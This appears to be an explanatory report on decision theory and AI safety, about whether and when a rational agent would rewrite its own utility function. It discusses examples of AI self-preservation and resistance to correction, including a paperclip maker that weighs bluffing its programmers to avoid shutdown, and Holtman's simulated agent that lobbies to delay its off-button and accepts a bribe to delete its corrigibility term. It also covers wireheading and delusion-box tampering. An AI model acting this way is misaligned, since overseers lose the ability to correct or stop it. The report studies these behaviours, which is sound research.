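# When a rational agent does better by changing its own utility function

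## Why a rational agent is expected to keep its utility function

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent prefers. Economists and decision theorists describe a rational agent as one that acts to maximize the expected value of this number. Economic theory mostly takes the function as given, but an agent that can rewrite itself, such as a program with access to its own code, can also choose whether to keep it. According to a well-known argument, it should, because a later version of the agent with different goals would do a poor job of achieving its present ones. The most important exceptions arise when someone or something outside the agent responds to which function it has.

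The expected number is the average over outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Take the common example of an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips in existence. Suppose it is choosing between two machines. The first is certain to make 100 paperclips, and the second has an even chance of making 300 or none. The expected number is 100 for the first machine and 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 0 = 150 for the second, so the agent picks the second, even though it has a 50% chance of making none. The machine's colour and the misery of the people who work it matter to the agent only if they change the number of paperclips.

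Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk, justifies describing agents by utility functions with the expected utility theorem of economics. He argues that an agent that does not behave as if it maximised some utility function can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who can therefore drive in circles for ever, paying for each leg and never improving on the starting point. How much an agent loses in this way depends on its surroundings. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes a parallel point about incoherent beliefs, which do little harm to an agent that never meets a clever bookmaker.

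A machine's utility function takes up memory, where the agent or an intruder can overwrite it and anyone with the right access can read it. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau model this formally by placing agents in environments that can both read and write the agent's program. The function may be hard to find. Omohundro expects that designers will at first bury a system's goals in a complicated algorithm, and that the system will then have reason to spell them out, since it can hardly ensure that later modifications serve its present goals while those goals remain obscure.

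U0 is the agent's original utility function, which it holds while it considers a change. U1 is the new function it would hold afterwards. The successor is the agent after the change, acting on whatever function it then holds.

### The preservation argument

The best-known version of the argument is in Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008). Bostrom restated it in 2012 under the name "goal-content integrity".

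1. The agent compares its options by expected U0. While it is still deciding, it has no other standard.
2. Whatever function the agent holds later will steer what it does later.
3. A successor that acts on U1 will bring about outcomes that score well by U1. These score well by U0 only where the two functions happen to agree.
4. By U0, then, a future in the successor's hands is no better than a future in which the agent keeps U0, and usually much worse. The agent turns the change down.

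*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) illustrates the first step with a paperclip maker that considers switching to thumbtacks. Since it has not switched yet, it judges both goals by the number of paperclips they would produce, and so it will probably reject the change. Omohundro's example is a book-loving agent that a malicious arsonist persuades to burn books. After the change, the agent would actively work against its original goal.

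If the argument is right, an agent has reason to protect its utility function as well as decline such offers. A single change to the function alters everything the agent does afterwards, so a small error during an upgrade could lose more utility, as measured by U0, than the upgrade gains. Omohundro concludes that a self-improving system would study itself closely before changing its own code, and would guard the function against tampering. Bostrom adds that the argument applies only to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. Subgoals change all the time as the agent learns. He also thinks that for software the reason to keep one's goals is in a sense more basic than the reason to survive, because a program that can make exact copies of itself need not care about any particular copy, as long as something continues to pursue the same goals.

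These arguments allow exceptions, and neither author claimed otherwise. Omohundro's claim is about "almost all systems", and by a "drive" he means a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to reach a similarly qualified result: even for an agent whose basic desires are chosen at random, instrumental rationality biases it towards keeping them.

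The gap is in step 4, which compares what the agent would do with U0 to what the successor would do with U1 and assumes that everything else in the world is the same in both futures. Both authors knew of cases where this assumption is false, including a few stranger ones.

| Why the agent might change its function | Omohundro | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| The function refers to itself | Utility is the total time for which the stored function has the value zero | A final goal of becoming an agent that certain values, such as compassion, motivate |
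| Storage is costly | The agent deletes portions it expects never to use | The agent drops a part whose cost is large compared with the chance that it will matter |
| Others read the function and draw conclusions | A visible taste for revenge deters attackers | A visible final goal of honouring commitments wins the trust of partners |
| Others care which function the agent holds | (not listed) | The agent changes in order to satisfy, or to frustrate, their preferences |

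Bostrom's footnotes contain two more cases in which an agent might change its goals. An agent whose picture of the world changes may have to translate its goals into the new picture. An agent that treats its own choices as evidence about the choices of similar agents elsewhere might adopt a goal that is altruistic towards them, because doing so would be evidence that they will do the same.

Omohundro traces all his exceptions to the fact that the utility function exists physically in the world. He dismisses the self-referring function as obscure and the storage case as unlikely to matter, and finds the deterrent, which he credits to Carl Shulman, more interesting. That ranking seems right, because the first two exceptions, which could hold for an agent alone in the universe, depend on peculiarities of its goals or hardware. The social exceptions can apply to an agent with ordinary goals and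 unlimited memory if other agents are present.

Ordinary learning can change an agent's behaviour without changing its utility function, so it is not one of the exceptions, though it can look like one. Miller and colleagues describe an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. When the agent finds a proof, its behaviour may change completely. Its utility function already covered both possibilities, so the agent has no need to rewrite it, except perhaps to save the memory used by the part that no longer applies.

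### Does rationality require keeping one's goals?

Another objection to the argument applies even if the rest of the world stays the same. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for reasons). The preservation argument appeals only to means-rationality. They say an agent violates means-rationality only by failing to take the means to a goal it currently has, and an agent that has abandoned a goal no longer has it.

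*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* includes a case that a critic simplifies in the LessWrong discussion of the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints all day but doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer has the goal, so she doesn't paint. Since she worked toward the goal for as long as she had it, the case raises the question of when, if ever, she was irrational.

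The critic replies that she was irrational on the first day, when she decided against the button. She still wanted a blue wall, and she chose something she knew would prevent one. Southan and colleagues anticipated this reply, which they call the delay objection. They answer that means-rationality normally forbids throwing away means that one will need later, but that the goal itself is a special case, because by the time the failure occurs, the agent no longer has the goal. The critic responds that an agent can be means-irrational without failing at anything, if it does not take a necessary means, and keeping the goal was a necessary means to the blue wall.

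Another participant put the disagreement into symbols. Let V_t be the function the agent holds at time t and s_t the state of the world at that time. One kind of agent maximises the expected sum of V_0(s_t), which scores every future state by the function it holds now. Another maximises the expected sum of V_t(s_t), which scores each state by the function it will hold then. The first agent protects its goals. The second does not, but it is not indifferent to them either, because it would want to switch at once to a goal that is trivially easy to satisfy.

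In the same discussion, Southan agreed that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it, and that an AI might keep its goals for other reasons, including the way people happen to build it. The paper disputes the claim that instrumental rationality alone forbids any rational agent, however alien, to abandon a goal. One critic objected that an agent doesn't really have a goal if it has no desire to see it achieved. Southan replied that he still had to elaborate on this issue and was writing a paper about it. Another participant wanted to reserve the term "terminal goal" for things an agent cares about in the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. Southan defended a broader definition that includes any end an agent pursues for its own sake.

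So the dispute is largely about what it takes to have a goal. For an agent that maximises expected utility in the sense used here, the critic is right by definition. U0 assigns numbers to whole futures, and a future with an unpainted wall gets a low number no matter what Marian wants by then. The timing objection may still apply to some other things we would call goals.

### The test for a change

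By the same definition, the agent replaces U0 with U1 when it expects U0 to be higher after the change than if it kept U0. Miller and colleagues state nearly the same rule, and add that it will usually favour a change only if the agent cares how others will treat it and others can at least partly observe its utility function. An agent so powerful that nobody else's conduct affects it would have little reason to change.

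It helps to divide the difference in two. The *response gain* is what U0 gains because others, or the environment, treat the changed agent differently. The *conduct loss* is what U0 loses because the successor acts on U1. Write V(a, b) for expected U0 when the agent acts on function a while the world treats it as a holder of function b. Then:

V(U1, U1) − V(U0, U0) = [V(U0, U1) − V(U0, U0)] − [V(U0, U1) − V(U1, U1)]

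The first bracket is the response gain and the second is the conduct loss. The term they share, V(U0, U1), describes a perfect bluff, where the agent keeps U0 but everyone treats it as though it had changed its utility function.

Miller and colleagues give an example that fits the formula. The programmers of a paperclip-making machine discover that it has become much more intelligent than they intended, and they consider switching it off. The machine rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires. The example has no numbers, so suppose that if the machine kept U0, the programmers would switch it off with 90% probability, and that it would make a million paperclips if left running. Suppose also that with the new function it would make half a million paperclips and face no risk of being switched off.

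| | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|
| Keep U0 | 100,000 |
| Install U1 | 500,000 |
| Keep U0 and bluff perfectly | 1,000,000 |

The response gain is 900,000 paperclips and the conduct loss is 500,000, so the change is worth 400,000 paperclips to an agent that cares only about paperclips. A perfect bluff would be worth more, but the machine in the story considers bluffing and decides that the programmers are too likely to catch it.

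If the agent plans competently, the conduct loss is never below zero: with the world's treatment held fixed, no function serves U0 better than U0 itself. This is the sound core of the preservation argument. When the response gain is zero, a change can at best break even. The response gain can have either sign, and nothing in the argument limits its size. (The formula leaves out memory saved and any value that U0 places directly on the agent's own goals. Those would enter as separate terms.)

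### Why not copy the behaviour and keep the function?

Miller and colleagues raise a difficulty with the idea that an agent can gain by changing its utility function. Let π be the best behaviour by the agent's current function, U0, and π′ the best behaviour by the new function, U1. If changing from U0 to U1 helps the agent by U0's standard, then π′ scores higher by U0 than π does, which seems to contradict the definition of π. And if π′ is better, it is unclear why the agent would not simply follow π′ and keep its function.

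Their answer to the riddle is a case in which a villain with a gun and a neuroscanner can see the agent's utility function, U0. Unless the agent changes it, the villain will shoot the agent and then destroy everything of value under U0. If the agent keeps U0 and copies every outward movement that its successor with the new function would have made, the scanner still shows U0 and the villain still shoots. The agent doesn't get the successor's score, because part of that score came from the villain's response to the rewriting. Rewriting the function is itself something the agent does, but the riddle left it off the list of available behaviours. Including it removes the contradiction, because the best behaviour by U0 then includes giving up U0.

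In some cases, an agent can get the benefit of changing its goals without changing them. Bostrom says that his agent, which treats its choices as evidence about others, could get an equivalent result by choosing at each moment to act as if it had the altruistic goals. This works because the result depends on the agent's acts, and nobody inspects its stored utility function. More generally, an agent has no need to change its utility function if others would treat it the same way when it kept U0 and reliably acted as its successor would. Reliability matters because an agent that still has U0 may have reason to stop acting this way once the danger has passed, and others may foresee this.

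### Wireheading

People sometimes confuse this kind of change with wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own measure of success. The name comes from experiments in which rats with wires in the pleasure centres of their brains pressed a button for stimulation and refused food. Omohundro gives the example of a chess program with an internal register that counts its wins. The easiest way to raise the count is to increment the register and never play, but this increases the program's utility only if its utility is the count itself rather than winning actual games.

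Miller and colleagues conclude that an agent that wireheads has kept its goal, and that its designers were mistaken about what that goal was. They thought their chess agent's goal was to win, when it was actually to get a large number in a register, and the agent played chess only until it found a quicker way to do that. Agents without a simple counter can also be drawn to wireheading. When Ring and Orseau gave four kinds of agent the power to control their own inputs, this undermined the utility function of three of them, and only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved as expected.

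An agent judges a new utility function by its current one, so it has no reason to adopt a function just because it is easy to satisfy. If the paperclip maker adopted a function that assigns a billion to every outcome, its successor would get a billion whatever happened. But the paperclip maker would make the choice while it still held U0, so it would count the paperclips the successor was likely to make and decline. The machine that took on its programmers' desires used the same test and accepted because it expected the change to lead to more paperclips.

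## The proof of goal preservation and the assumption it needs

The paperclip maker turned down the easily satisfied function because it judged the change by U0 and foresaw what its successor would do. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) modelled agents that can lack either of these habits and proved that an agent with both makes only harmless changes to itself. Their proof also assumes that what happens next in the rest of the world may depend on the agent's outward acts, but not on the changes it makes to itself.

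### An agent that picks its own successor

At each time step in the model, the agent acts and the environment returns a percept, which is what the agent observes. The history is the list of acts and percepts so far. The agent's belief, ρ, assigns a probability to each possible percept, given the history and the latest act. Its utility function gives each history a score between 0 and 1. The agent maximises the expected sum of these scores over all future steps, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1.

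Each action has two parts. The outward part, a_t, affects the world, as a chess move does. The inward part picks either the agent's next policy, which is a rule that selects an action for every possible history, or its next utility function, u_{t+1}, from which the policy follows. To stay as it is, the agent picks u_{t+1} = u_t. Choosing a utility function gives the agent as much freedom as choosing a policy, because every policy is the best one for some utility function, such as one that gives a score of 1 whenever the latest action is the one the policy prescribes.

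The agent can make any of these changes at any step, and it knows what each would do. Everitt and colleagues exaggerate its power on purpose, since an agent that does not misuse an unlimited ability to rewrite itself will not misuse a limited one. They leave how an agent would learn what its changes do to later work.

The running example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and receives a reward that depends on legal moves and wins. The agent discovers a bug that changes its utility function to the constant 1 if it types a certain command instead of a move. Whether it types the command depends on which of three ways it uses to calculate the value of an action. In the table, h′ is the history after the current step, π is the agent's present policy, π_{t+1} is the policy it would have after the change, and V(h′, π) is the value of continuing from h′ with policy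 π. E is the average over possible percepts.

| Agent | Value of an action | Attitude to changing itself | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[u_{t+1}(h′) + γV(h′, π)] | Seeks it | Comes to care only about survival |
| Ignorant | E[u_t(h′) + γV(h′, π)] | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | E[u_t(h′) + γV(h′, π_{t+1})] | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

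The hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will hold at that step. This is the agent in the LessWrong discussion that would switch at once to a trivially easy goal. By Theorem 14, installing the constant function is optimal for it. The chess agent then expects a score of 1 at every step forever, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9, and no policy can do better. However, it may not win any of the games its designers wanted it to win.

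The ignorant agent scores the future by its current utility function, but it expects to keep following its present policy whatever it does to itself. Theorem 15 shows that this agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in how they change the agent at one step. So the chess agent might or might not type the command. A Mars rover that damages its own computer by driving into a rock makes the same kind of mistake if it didn't foresee that the collision would affect its later decisions.

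The realistic agent also judges outcomes by its current utility function, but it predicts its future acts from the policy it would actually have. It leaves the bug alone because a successor with the constant utility function would win fewer games.

Theorem 16 covers the realistic agent. Let u_1 be the agent's initial utility function (U0 in this report), and suppose that its initial policy is optimal by the realistic formula. Then, whatever percepts arrive, every policy the agent later installs will choose acts that score exactly as high by u_1 as those the initial policy would have chosen. The agent may still change itself within this limit, for example by installing faster code that behaves the same way, or by replacing u_1 with half of u_1, which ranks all its options in the same order.

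The guarantee holds only along the path the agent takes. Suppose the chess agent moves a knight and installs a new policy at the same time. The new policy must play well after every possible reply to the knight move, but it could play terribly in the games that would have followed a queen move. Everitt and colleagues point out that this should never affect what the agent does, because those games never happen. That seems right as long as nobody else reacts to what the agent would do in situations that don't arise, as people do when they respond to threats and promises.

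### Where the proof uses the assumption

Assumption 8, modification independence, concerns any two histories that have the same outward acts and percepts and differ only in the changes the agent made to itself. The agent's belief must give the same probabilities for the next percept after both histories, and every utility function it might adopt must give both the same score. Everitt and colleagues call the requirement on beliefs "mainly a technical assumption". They consider it reasonable if the agent's internals are secure enough that percepts cannot depend on how the agent modifies itself.

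The proof goes forward one step at a time and derives a contradiction:

1. The initial policy is optimal by u_1. This is a premise of the theorem.
2. Suppose the agent has acted optimally up to and including step t, where it chose the outward act a and a successor S. Suppose also that S would act suboptimally by u_1 after at least one percept, e*.
3. After every percept, the initial policy would do at least as well as S by u_1, and after e* it would do strictly better.
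4. Now consider a different action at step t, with the same outward act a but with the initial policy as the successor. The initial policy does as well in this history as it would have done in the history where the agent installed S. *This uses modification independence*, since the two histories record different changes.
5. Average over the possible percepts. The outward act is the same in both cases, so the percepts have the same probabilities. *This uses modification independence again.* The belief gives every percept some probability, so the advantage after e* makes the whole average strictly higher.
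6. The alternative action therefore beats the one the agent took at step t, which contradicts the supposition that the agent acted optimally there.

Without modification independence, the agent's choice of successor affects which percept it gets, so the averages in step 5 use different probabilities. The alternative can then be better after each percept and still be worse on average.

Suppose U0 counts paperclips. An agent that keeps U0 makes 100, and a successor with U1 makes none. The environment may also deliver 150 paperclips.

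| | No delivery | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Keep U0 | 100 | 250 |
| Install U1 | 0 | 150 |

Keeping U0 is better by 100 in both columns, as in step 3 of the proof. If the environment cannot respond to the change, the 150 paperclips come either way or not at all, so the agent compares two numbers in the same column and keeps U0. But if the environment delivers the paperclips because of the change, the agent chooses between 100 in the top left cell and 150 in the bottom right. It installs U1, because the response gain of 150 exceeds the conduct loss of 100.

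The delivery does not have to be certain. If its probability is p after the change and q otherwise, the change is worth 150(p − q) − 100 paperclips to the agent, so it pays whenever p exceeds q by more than two thirds. Modification independence sets p equal to q, which makes the response gain zero. (In the model every percept has some probability, so certainty is strictly not allowed. With p at 99% and q at 1%, installing U1 yields 148.5 paperclips on average and keeping U0 yields 101.5.)

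The agent in this example is fully realistic, because it foresees that its successor will make no paperclips and judges that future by U0. The example violates one of Theorem 16's premises, so it does not refute the theorem. But it shows that foreseeing the results of a change and judging them by the current utility function are not enough to stop an agent from changing that function.

The assumption also bears on the riddle from Miller and colleagues about copying the successor's behaviour. Everitt and colleagues prove in Lemma 19 that any policy that rewrites itself has exactly the same value as a policy that takes the same outward acts in response to each series of percepts but leaves out the inward part of each action. If the lemma applies, an agent can get anything it could get by rewriting itself simply by behaving as its successor would. The lemma does not cover the villain with the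 neuroscanner or the paperclip example, where an agent that keeps U0 and copies its successor's idleness ends up with no paperclips.

### How technical is the assumption?

A designer can make a utility function modification-independent by writing it so that it never refers to the agent's changes to itself. This restriction excludes the self-referring functions that Omohundro and Bostrom listed as exceptions, and it is arguably an advantage. The obvious way to stop an agent from tampering with itself is to penalise every change, but that would also penalise useful changes, like the faster code, and it might be hard to write a function that allowed only useful ones. Theorem 16 shows that the penalty is unnecessary when the other conditions hold.

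Writing a good utility function does not determine whether the environment responds to the agent's changes. A designer could build an agent that believed the environment would never respond, since ρ is only the agent's belief. Theorem 16 would hold for this agent. It would keep U0 and finish with 100 paperclips when it could have had 150, wrongly believing that nothing better was available. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the utility the agent expects, so their measure would not show the loss. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), which reuses their model, makes the assumption about the correct belief as well as the agent's own.

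Part of what Theorem 16 is meant to show does not depend on the assumption. Everitt and colleagues remark that it is "nearly tautological" for realistic agents to do well by u_1, since that is the quantity they maximise. This is still true when the environment rewards a change of utility function, because the agent that takes the 150 paperclips does better by U0 than one that refuses. The assumption adds a guarantee that the successor will go on acting as well by U0 as the original agent would. Designers may care about this even if the change is worthwhile by U0. If they made U0 a count of paperclips but were also relying on how a paperclip maker behaves, a successor with other goals could unpleasantly surprise them.

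Summaries of the result tend to omit the condition on the environment. The abstract of the 2016 paper calls the possibility of self-modification "harmless if and only if" the agent anticipates the consequences of its changes and evaluates the future by its current utility function. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three assumptions behind the result. The agent must evaluate future scenarios by its current utility function, it must be able to predict how changes to itself will affect its policy, and its reward function must not endorse such changes. The review adds that common learning algorithms can fail these conditions. Q-learning, for example, fails the prediction requirement. But none of the three assumptions limits how the environment may respond.

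Modification independence is also stricter than the conclusion requires. An environment that punished every change would violate it, but would give the agent even more reason to keep U0. The conclusion requires only that the response gain never exceed the conduct loss. A *benign* environment, one that neither rewards the agent for replacing its utility function nor replaces that function by force, is enough.

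### Hibbard's versions

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved a weaker result and was more explicit about the environment. His agent also chooses an act and a next policy at each step, taking the pair with the highest expected value. In Proposition 4, he proves that the agent always chooses itself as its successor if the discount factor is constant, the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, and the environment can neither read nor modify the agent's program.

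Suppose some other policy, combined with some act, has a higher value than the agent's own policy combined with any act, including the same one. The same act leads to the same probabilities of each observation, so the other policy must do better after at least one observation. But this is impossible, because the agent's own policy by definition picks the best available pair of policy and act after every observation. The comparison fails if the environment can read the program, because the same act may then lead to different probabilities.

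Hibbard (2015) restates the result as Proposition 8.1 of *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. The environment must now have no access to the agent "other than via observations and actions", and the agent must have enough computing power to evaluate all its options. This is close to an ordinary-language statement of modification independence. The ban on write access also has a counterpart in the model of Everitt and colleagues, where only the agent's own action determines what the agent will be next. They say in a footnote that they do not consider somebody else changing the utility function.

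The two results treat ties differently. Hibbard stipulates that the agent keeps its policy when a change would be exactly as good, reasoning that the change isn't worth the trouble. This shows that there is an optimal policy that never changes itself, but Everitt and colleagues point out that such a policy also exists for ignorant agents, which may damage themselves at any moment. Theorem 16 rules out harmful changes however the agent breaks ties.

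Hibbard also notes that his proposition agrees with Schmidhuber's conclusion about the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code, including its utility function, only after proving that the rewrite is useful by its present utility function. Under that rule, a Gödel machine would still install U1 if it could prove that doing so was the only way to get the 150 paperclips.

Hibbard calls agents of this sort "Cartesian dualist" and treats them as a baseline for the harder case of agents that are part of their environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) similarly uses "dualistic" for agents that exist outside their environments and interact with them only in set ways. A real program runs on a computer that somebody else may be able to inspect. Hibbard suggests that such an agent could have a small secure memory, which the environment can neither read nor alter, to store keys for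 checking the rest of its memory for tampering. That would bring the agent closer to meeting the conditions of the proof, but it would have to defend the secure memory.

### Environments that can read and write the program

Ring and Orseau dropped both of Hibbard's restrictions. In their model, the agent's program is stored in the environment, and an infinitely fast external computer runs it. At each step the agent proposes the program it wants to run next, and the environment returns the one that will run, which may be different. The agent also has a "delusion box", which lets it alter its observations before they reach it. Theorem 16 does not protect against this, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. A realistic chess agent would keep its utility function but might tamper with the program that reports its wins.

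For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 as long as its program is the original one and 0 otherwise. They describe an environment that can punish this agent by deleting its program for one step whenever it chooses a certain action, and then restoring it. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never tries the action again, so it won't find out if the environment later stops deleting the program.

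Their four other agents differ in what they want:

- The reinforcement-learning agent wants reward, which arrives as part of its observations. With the delusion box it can give itself the maximum reward at every step for as long as its program is intact. In a simplified case, where the environment can replace it only with a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and gets no reward, the best such agent behaves exactly like the survival agent.
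- The goal-seeking agent wants its observations to show that it has reached a goal. It may first look for safety by hiding, removing threats or negotiating with the environment, and then use the box to fake success. Or it may pursue the goal in earnest, if doing so is not too dangerous. Ring and Orseau think the outcome depends heavily on the goal.
- The prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its next observation correctly, and the box can supply observations that are perfectly predictable. It too guards its program, but while it uses the box it cannot see danger coming, and whenever it looks at the world it makes prediction errors.
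- The knowledge-seeking agent wants observations that rule out as many theories of its environment as possible. The box cannot supply these. This agent protects its program because it needs intelligence to learn, but mere survival does not satisfy it, and it goes on exploring, somewhat more cautiously.

Ring and Orseau present most of this as "arguments" rather than proofs, and the results for reward and prediction rely on simplified cases with only two possible programs. Still, all four agents have reason to resist a forced rewrite, so write access by itself makes them more protective of their programs. Write access also means that this protection can fail, so an agent may lose its utility function without deciding to change it. That cannot happen in the model of Everitt and colleagues.

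An environment that can read an agent's program can also reward the agent for changing it. *Simpleton Gambit*, an Alignment Forum post, describes an agent that is offered a larger reward than it could get in any other way if it makes itself unable to take any further actions except some default. A utility-maximising agent accepts. If it has misjudged the offer, it gets very little and can no longer do anything about it. The paperclip example has the same structure, because the agent's successor makes nothing but the reward for the change more than makes up for the loss.

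Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, went further and let the environment compute the agent. The interaction then reduces to a sequence of agents, and ρ gives the probability that the environment will produce each possible next agent, given all the earlier ones. This covers environments that reward an agent for changing, punish it for refusing to change, or rewrite it by force. Because ρ could be anything, the framework is too general to support a proof of goal preservation. Hibbard makes the related complaint that it provides no way to compute ρ and so cannot be the basis of a solution for agents embedded in the world. A proof that an agent will keep its utility function has to restrict how the environment may treat the agent because of its internal makeup.

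## Bribes for a change, and a series of changes

The easiest way to break modification independence is to offer the agent a reward, such as the 150 paperclips, for replacing U0 with U1. Whether anyone could make such a deal depends on what the reward is, how large it is, and whether the agent receives it.

### What a bribe has to offer

The agent still holds U0 when it decides, so the payment must be valuable under U0. A paperclip maker would accept paperclips. Money is valuable only for what it buys, and after the change the successor decides how to spend it. If a paperclip maker accepts a million dollars to become a thumbtack maker, the successor will spend the money on thumbtacks. The briber would have to pay early enough for the agent to spend the money while it still wants paperclips, or pay in paperclips, though the successor may use those as wire for thumbtacks.

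The bribe must also exceed the conduct loss, which tends to grow with the agent's power and with the difference between the two functions. An agent that expects to turn a galaxy into paperclips would want roughly a galaxy's worth of them before it gave up that goal, and few bribers could offer that many. For a slight change to the agent's function, a briber might need to offer almost nothing.

Delivery is harder to arrange. If the briber hands over the paperclips first, the agent still has U0 and no longer has a reason to change. If the agent changes first, the briber already has what it wanted and can keep the paperclips. The changed agent may not complain, since it doesn't care about them. Doubts about delivery lower the value of the offer. To reduce them, a trusted third party could hold the paperclips and release them after checking the agent's code, or U1 could include a desire to collect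 the promised paperclips.

### The Bribal Cat

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulated a bribe that meets all these conditions. Holtman's main aim was to design a safety layer, a set of terms added to an agent's utility function, that makes the agent corrigible. A corrigible agent does not resist when authorised people correct it or switch it off.

The simulated agent runs a car factory. In each time step it can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 points each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 point each. The people it serves gradually turn against petrol cars, and at the end of step 6 they press a button to stop production. After that, every new petrol car scores −2. The agent can also lobby them to press the button earlier or later, but it builds only nine petrol cars in any step when it lobbies. A reward function assigns these points, and the agent's utility is their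 total over time, with each step counting 10% less than the one before.

Without a safety layer, the agent lobbies for delay whenever it has any power to. With enough lobbying power, it keeps the people from pressing the button for all 25 steps of the simulation. Holtman fixes this with a correction term, which adds a one-off amount to the agent's score when the people press the button. The amount equals what the agent would have scored if they had never pressed it, minus what it can still score now that they have. The agent then has nothing to gain from delay. It builds petrol cars until the end of step 6, switches to electric cars, and never lobbies.

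This agent is realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense, and without a bribe it behaves as their theorem would lead us to expect. In one test, Holtman let it change the score for electric cars before the button press without losing any production. The agent was indifferent to new scores below 2, since it would keep building petrol cars anyway, and it refused scores of 2 or more.

Just before step 3, the Bribal Cat unexpectedly appears and offers to create some new petrol cars if the agent deletes the correction term. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six. After accepting, the agent lobbies to delay the button press.

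The conduct loss explains the price. Under the original reward function, delaying the button press gains nothing, because the correction term compensates for any loss from the press. The successor's lobbying therefore wastes one petrol car per step. For example, seven steps of lobbying after the bribe would waste 4.7 cars after discounting, which is between four and six. The agent can also be certain that the Cat will deliver the cars, because the offer is part of the simulated physics, which the agent predicts without error.

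The simulator only computes the best action by the agent's reward function, so the result is not evidence about how any real system would respond to a bribe. It does show how small a bribe may be enough to remove a safety property. The agent values the correction term at about five cars because its successor would waste that many. The term may be worth far more to the people in the factory's world, since it keeps the agent from interfering with their decision, but the agent's calculation does not include its value to them.

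The agent also knows in advance that the Cat is coming, and in some runs it prepares. Holtman fixed the bribe at six cars and varied how far each act of lobbying moves the button press. When each act moves the press by three steps, the agent lobbies once in step 2, giving up one car to bring the press forward from the end of step 6 to the end of step 3, the step in which it takes the bribe. Its successor then has no time to waste cars on lobbying. When each act moves the press by one and a half steps, the agent lobbies twice, with the same result.

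Holtman finds this "very encouraging from a safety standpoint", because an agent that expects to lose its reward function tries to leave its successor in a position to do well according to the old one. But the agent prepares by manipulating the date of the button press, which the correction term was meant to prevent, and it does so while the term is still in place. Holtman leaves open whether a clever attacker could exploit such preparations, and whether extra penalties could block them.

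### A penalty for changing

One response is to penalize the agent for changing its reward function. Holtman does this by subtracting 10,000 points whenever the reward function in the next step differs from the present one. Each car is worth 2 points, so the bribe needed should rise by 5,000 cars. As expected, the agent now refuses 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006.

So the penalty raises the bribe needed, but a rich enough briber can still offer it. A larger penalty would keep out richer bribers, but Holtman describes two problems with making it too large. The agent would divert a lot of resources to protecting its reward function from very unlikely accidents, such as the impact of a giant meteorite. With a penalty of a billion points, preventing a one-in-a-million chance of such an accident would be worth 1,000 points, or 500 petrol cars. With an infinite penalty, the agent would build cars only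 as a means of protecting itself, because any reduction in the risk would outweigh any number of cars.

The other drawback of a high penalty is that it helps a different kind of attacker, who threatens to alter the function unless the agent pays two cars, worth 4 points. With the penalty of 10,000, paying is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an alteration by as little as 0.04 percentage points, so even a barely credible threat can work. Suppose the attacker threatens to delete the correction term, as in the Cat's bargain. Without the penalty, the agent would lose only about 10 points from the deletion, so it would pay only if doing so cut the risk by about 40 percentage points.

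Everitt and colleagues had rejected penalties partly because they also discourage useful changes. Holtman's penalty is narrower than the one they had in mind, because it applies only to changes in the reward function. The agent can still install faster code without penalty, but it would lose the full 10,000 points for a change as harmless as halving every score. Pressing the button is also exempt, because it changes which part of the reward function applies without changing the function itself. But if the designers found a mistake in the function and wanted to replace it without using the button, the penalty would give the agent a new and much stronger reason to stop them.

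### Buying a change in instalments

Since small changes are cheap, a briber who could never afford a large change might try to buy it as a series of small ones. The standard example is in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, a 2012 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander imagines offering Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die. But he might well accept $1 million to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to murder. He would still be a pacifist in practice, and he could give the money to a charity that saves lives.

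Suppose the original Gandhi would happily take five of these pills, for $5 million, and stop at 95% of his former reluctance. The decision about the sixth pill belongs to the Gandhi who has taken five, and he cares a little less about pacifism, so he is comfortable with dropping to 90%. If every Gandhi is willing to drop another five points, he will keep accepting deals that look acceptable to him at the time until he is killing everyone in sight.

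The money also becomes less useful to the original Gandhi as the series goes on. He gives the first few million to charity, but after many changes he may spend the money on something else.

This story works only if each Gandhi looks no further than the next few pills. A realistic agent would ask what its successors will do about later offers, which changes the outcome. Suppose there are exactly 100 pills, each of which removes one percentage point of the original reluctance. Each Gandhi wants as much money as he can get without ending up more than five points below his present level. We can work backwards from zero. A Gandhi at 5% or less will take all the remaining pills. A Gandhi at 6% foresees this and refuses the next pill, because zero is six points below him. A Gandhi at 7% to 11% will therefore stop at 6%, so a Gandhi at 12% refuses too. The same reasoning applies at every multiple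 of six up to 96%. The original Gandhi takes four pills, collects $4 million and stops at 96%.

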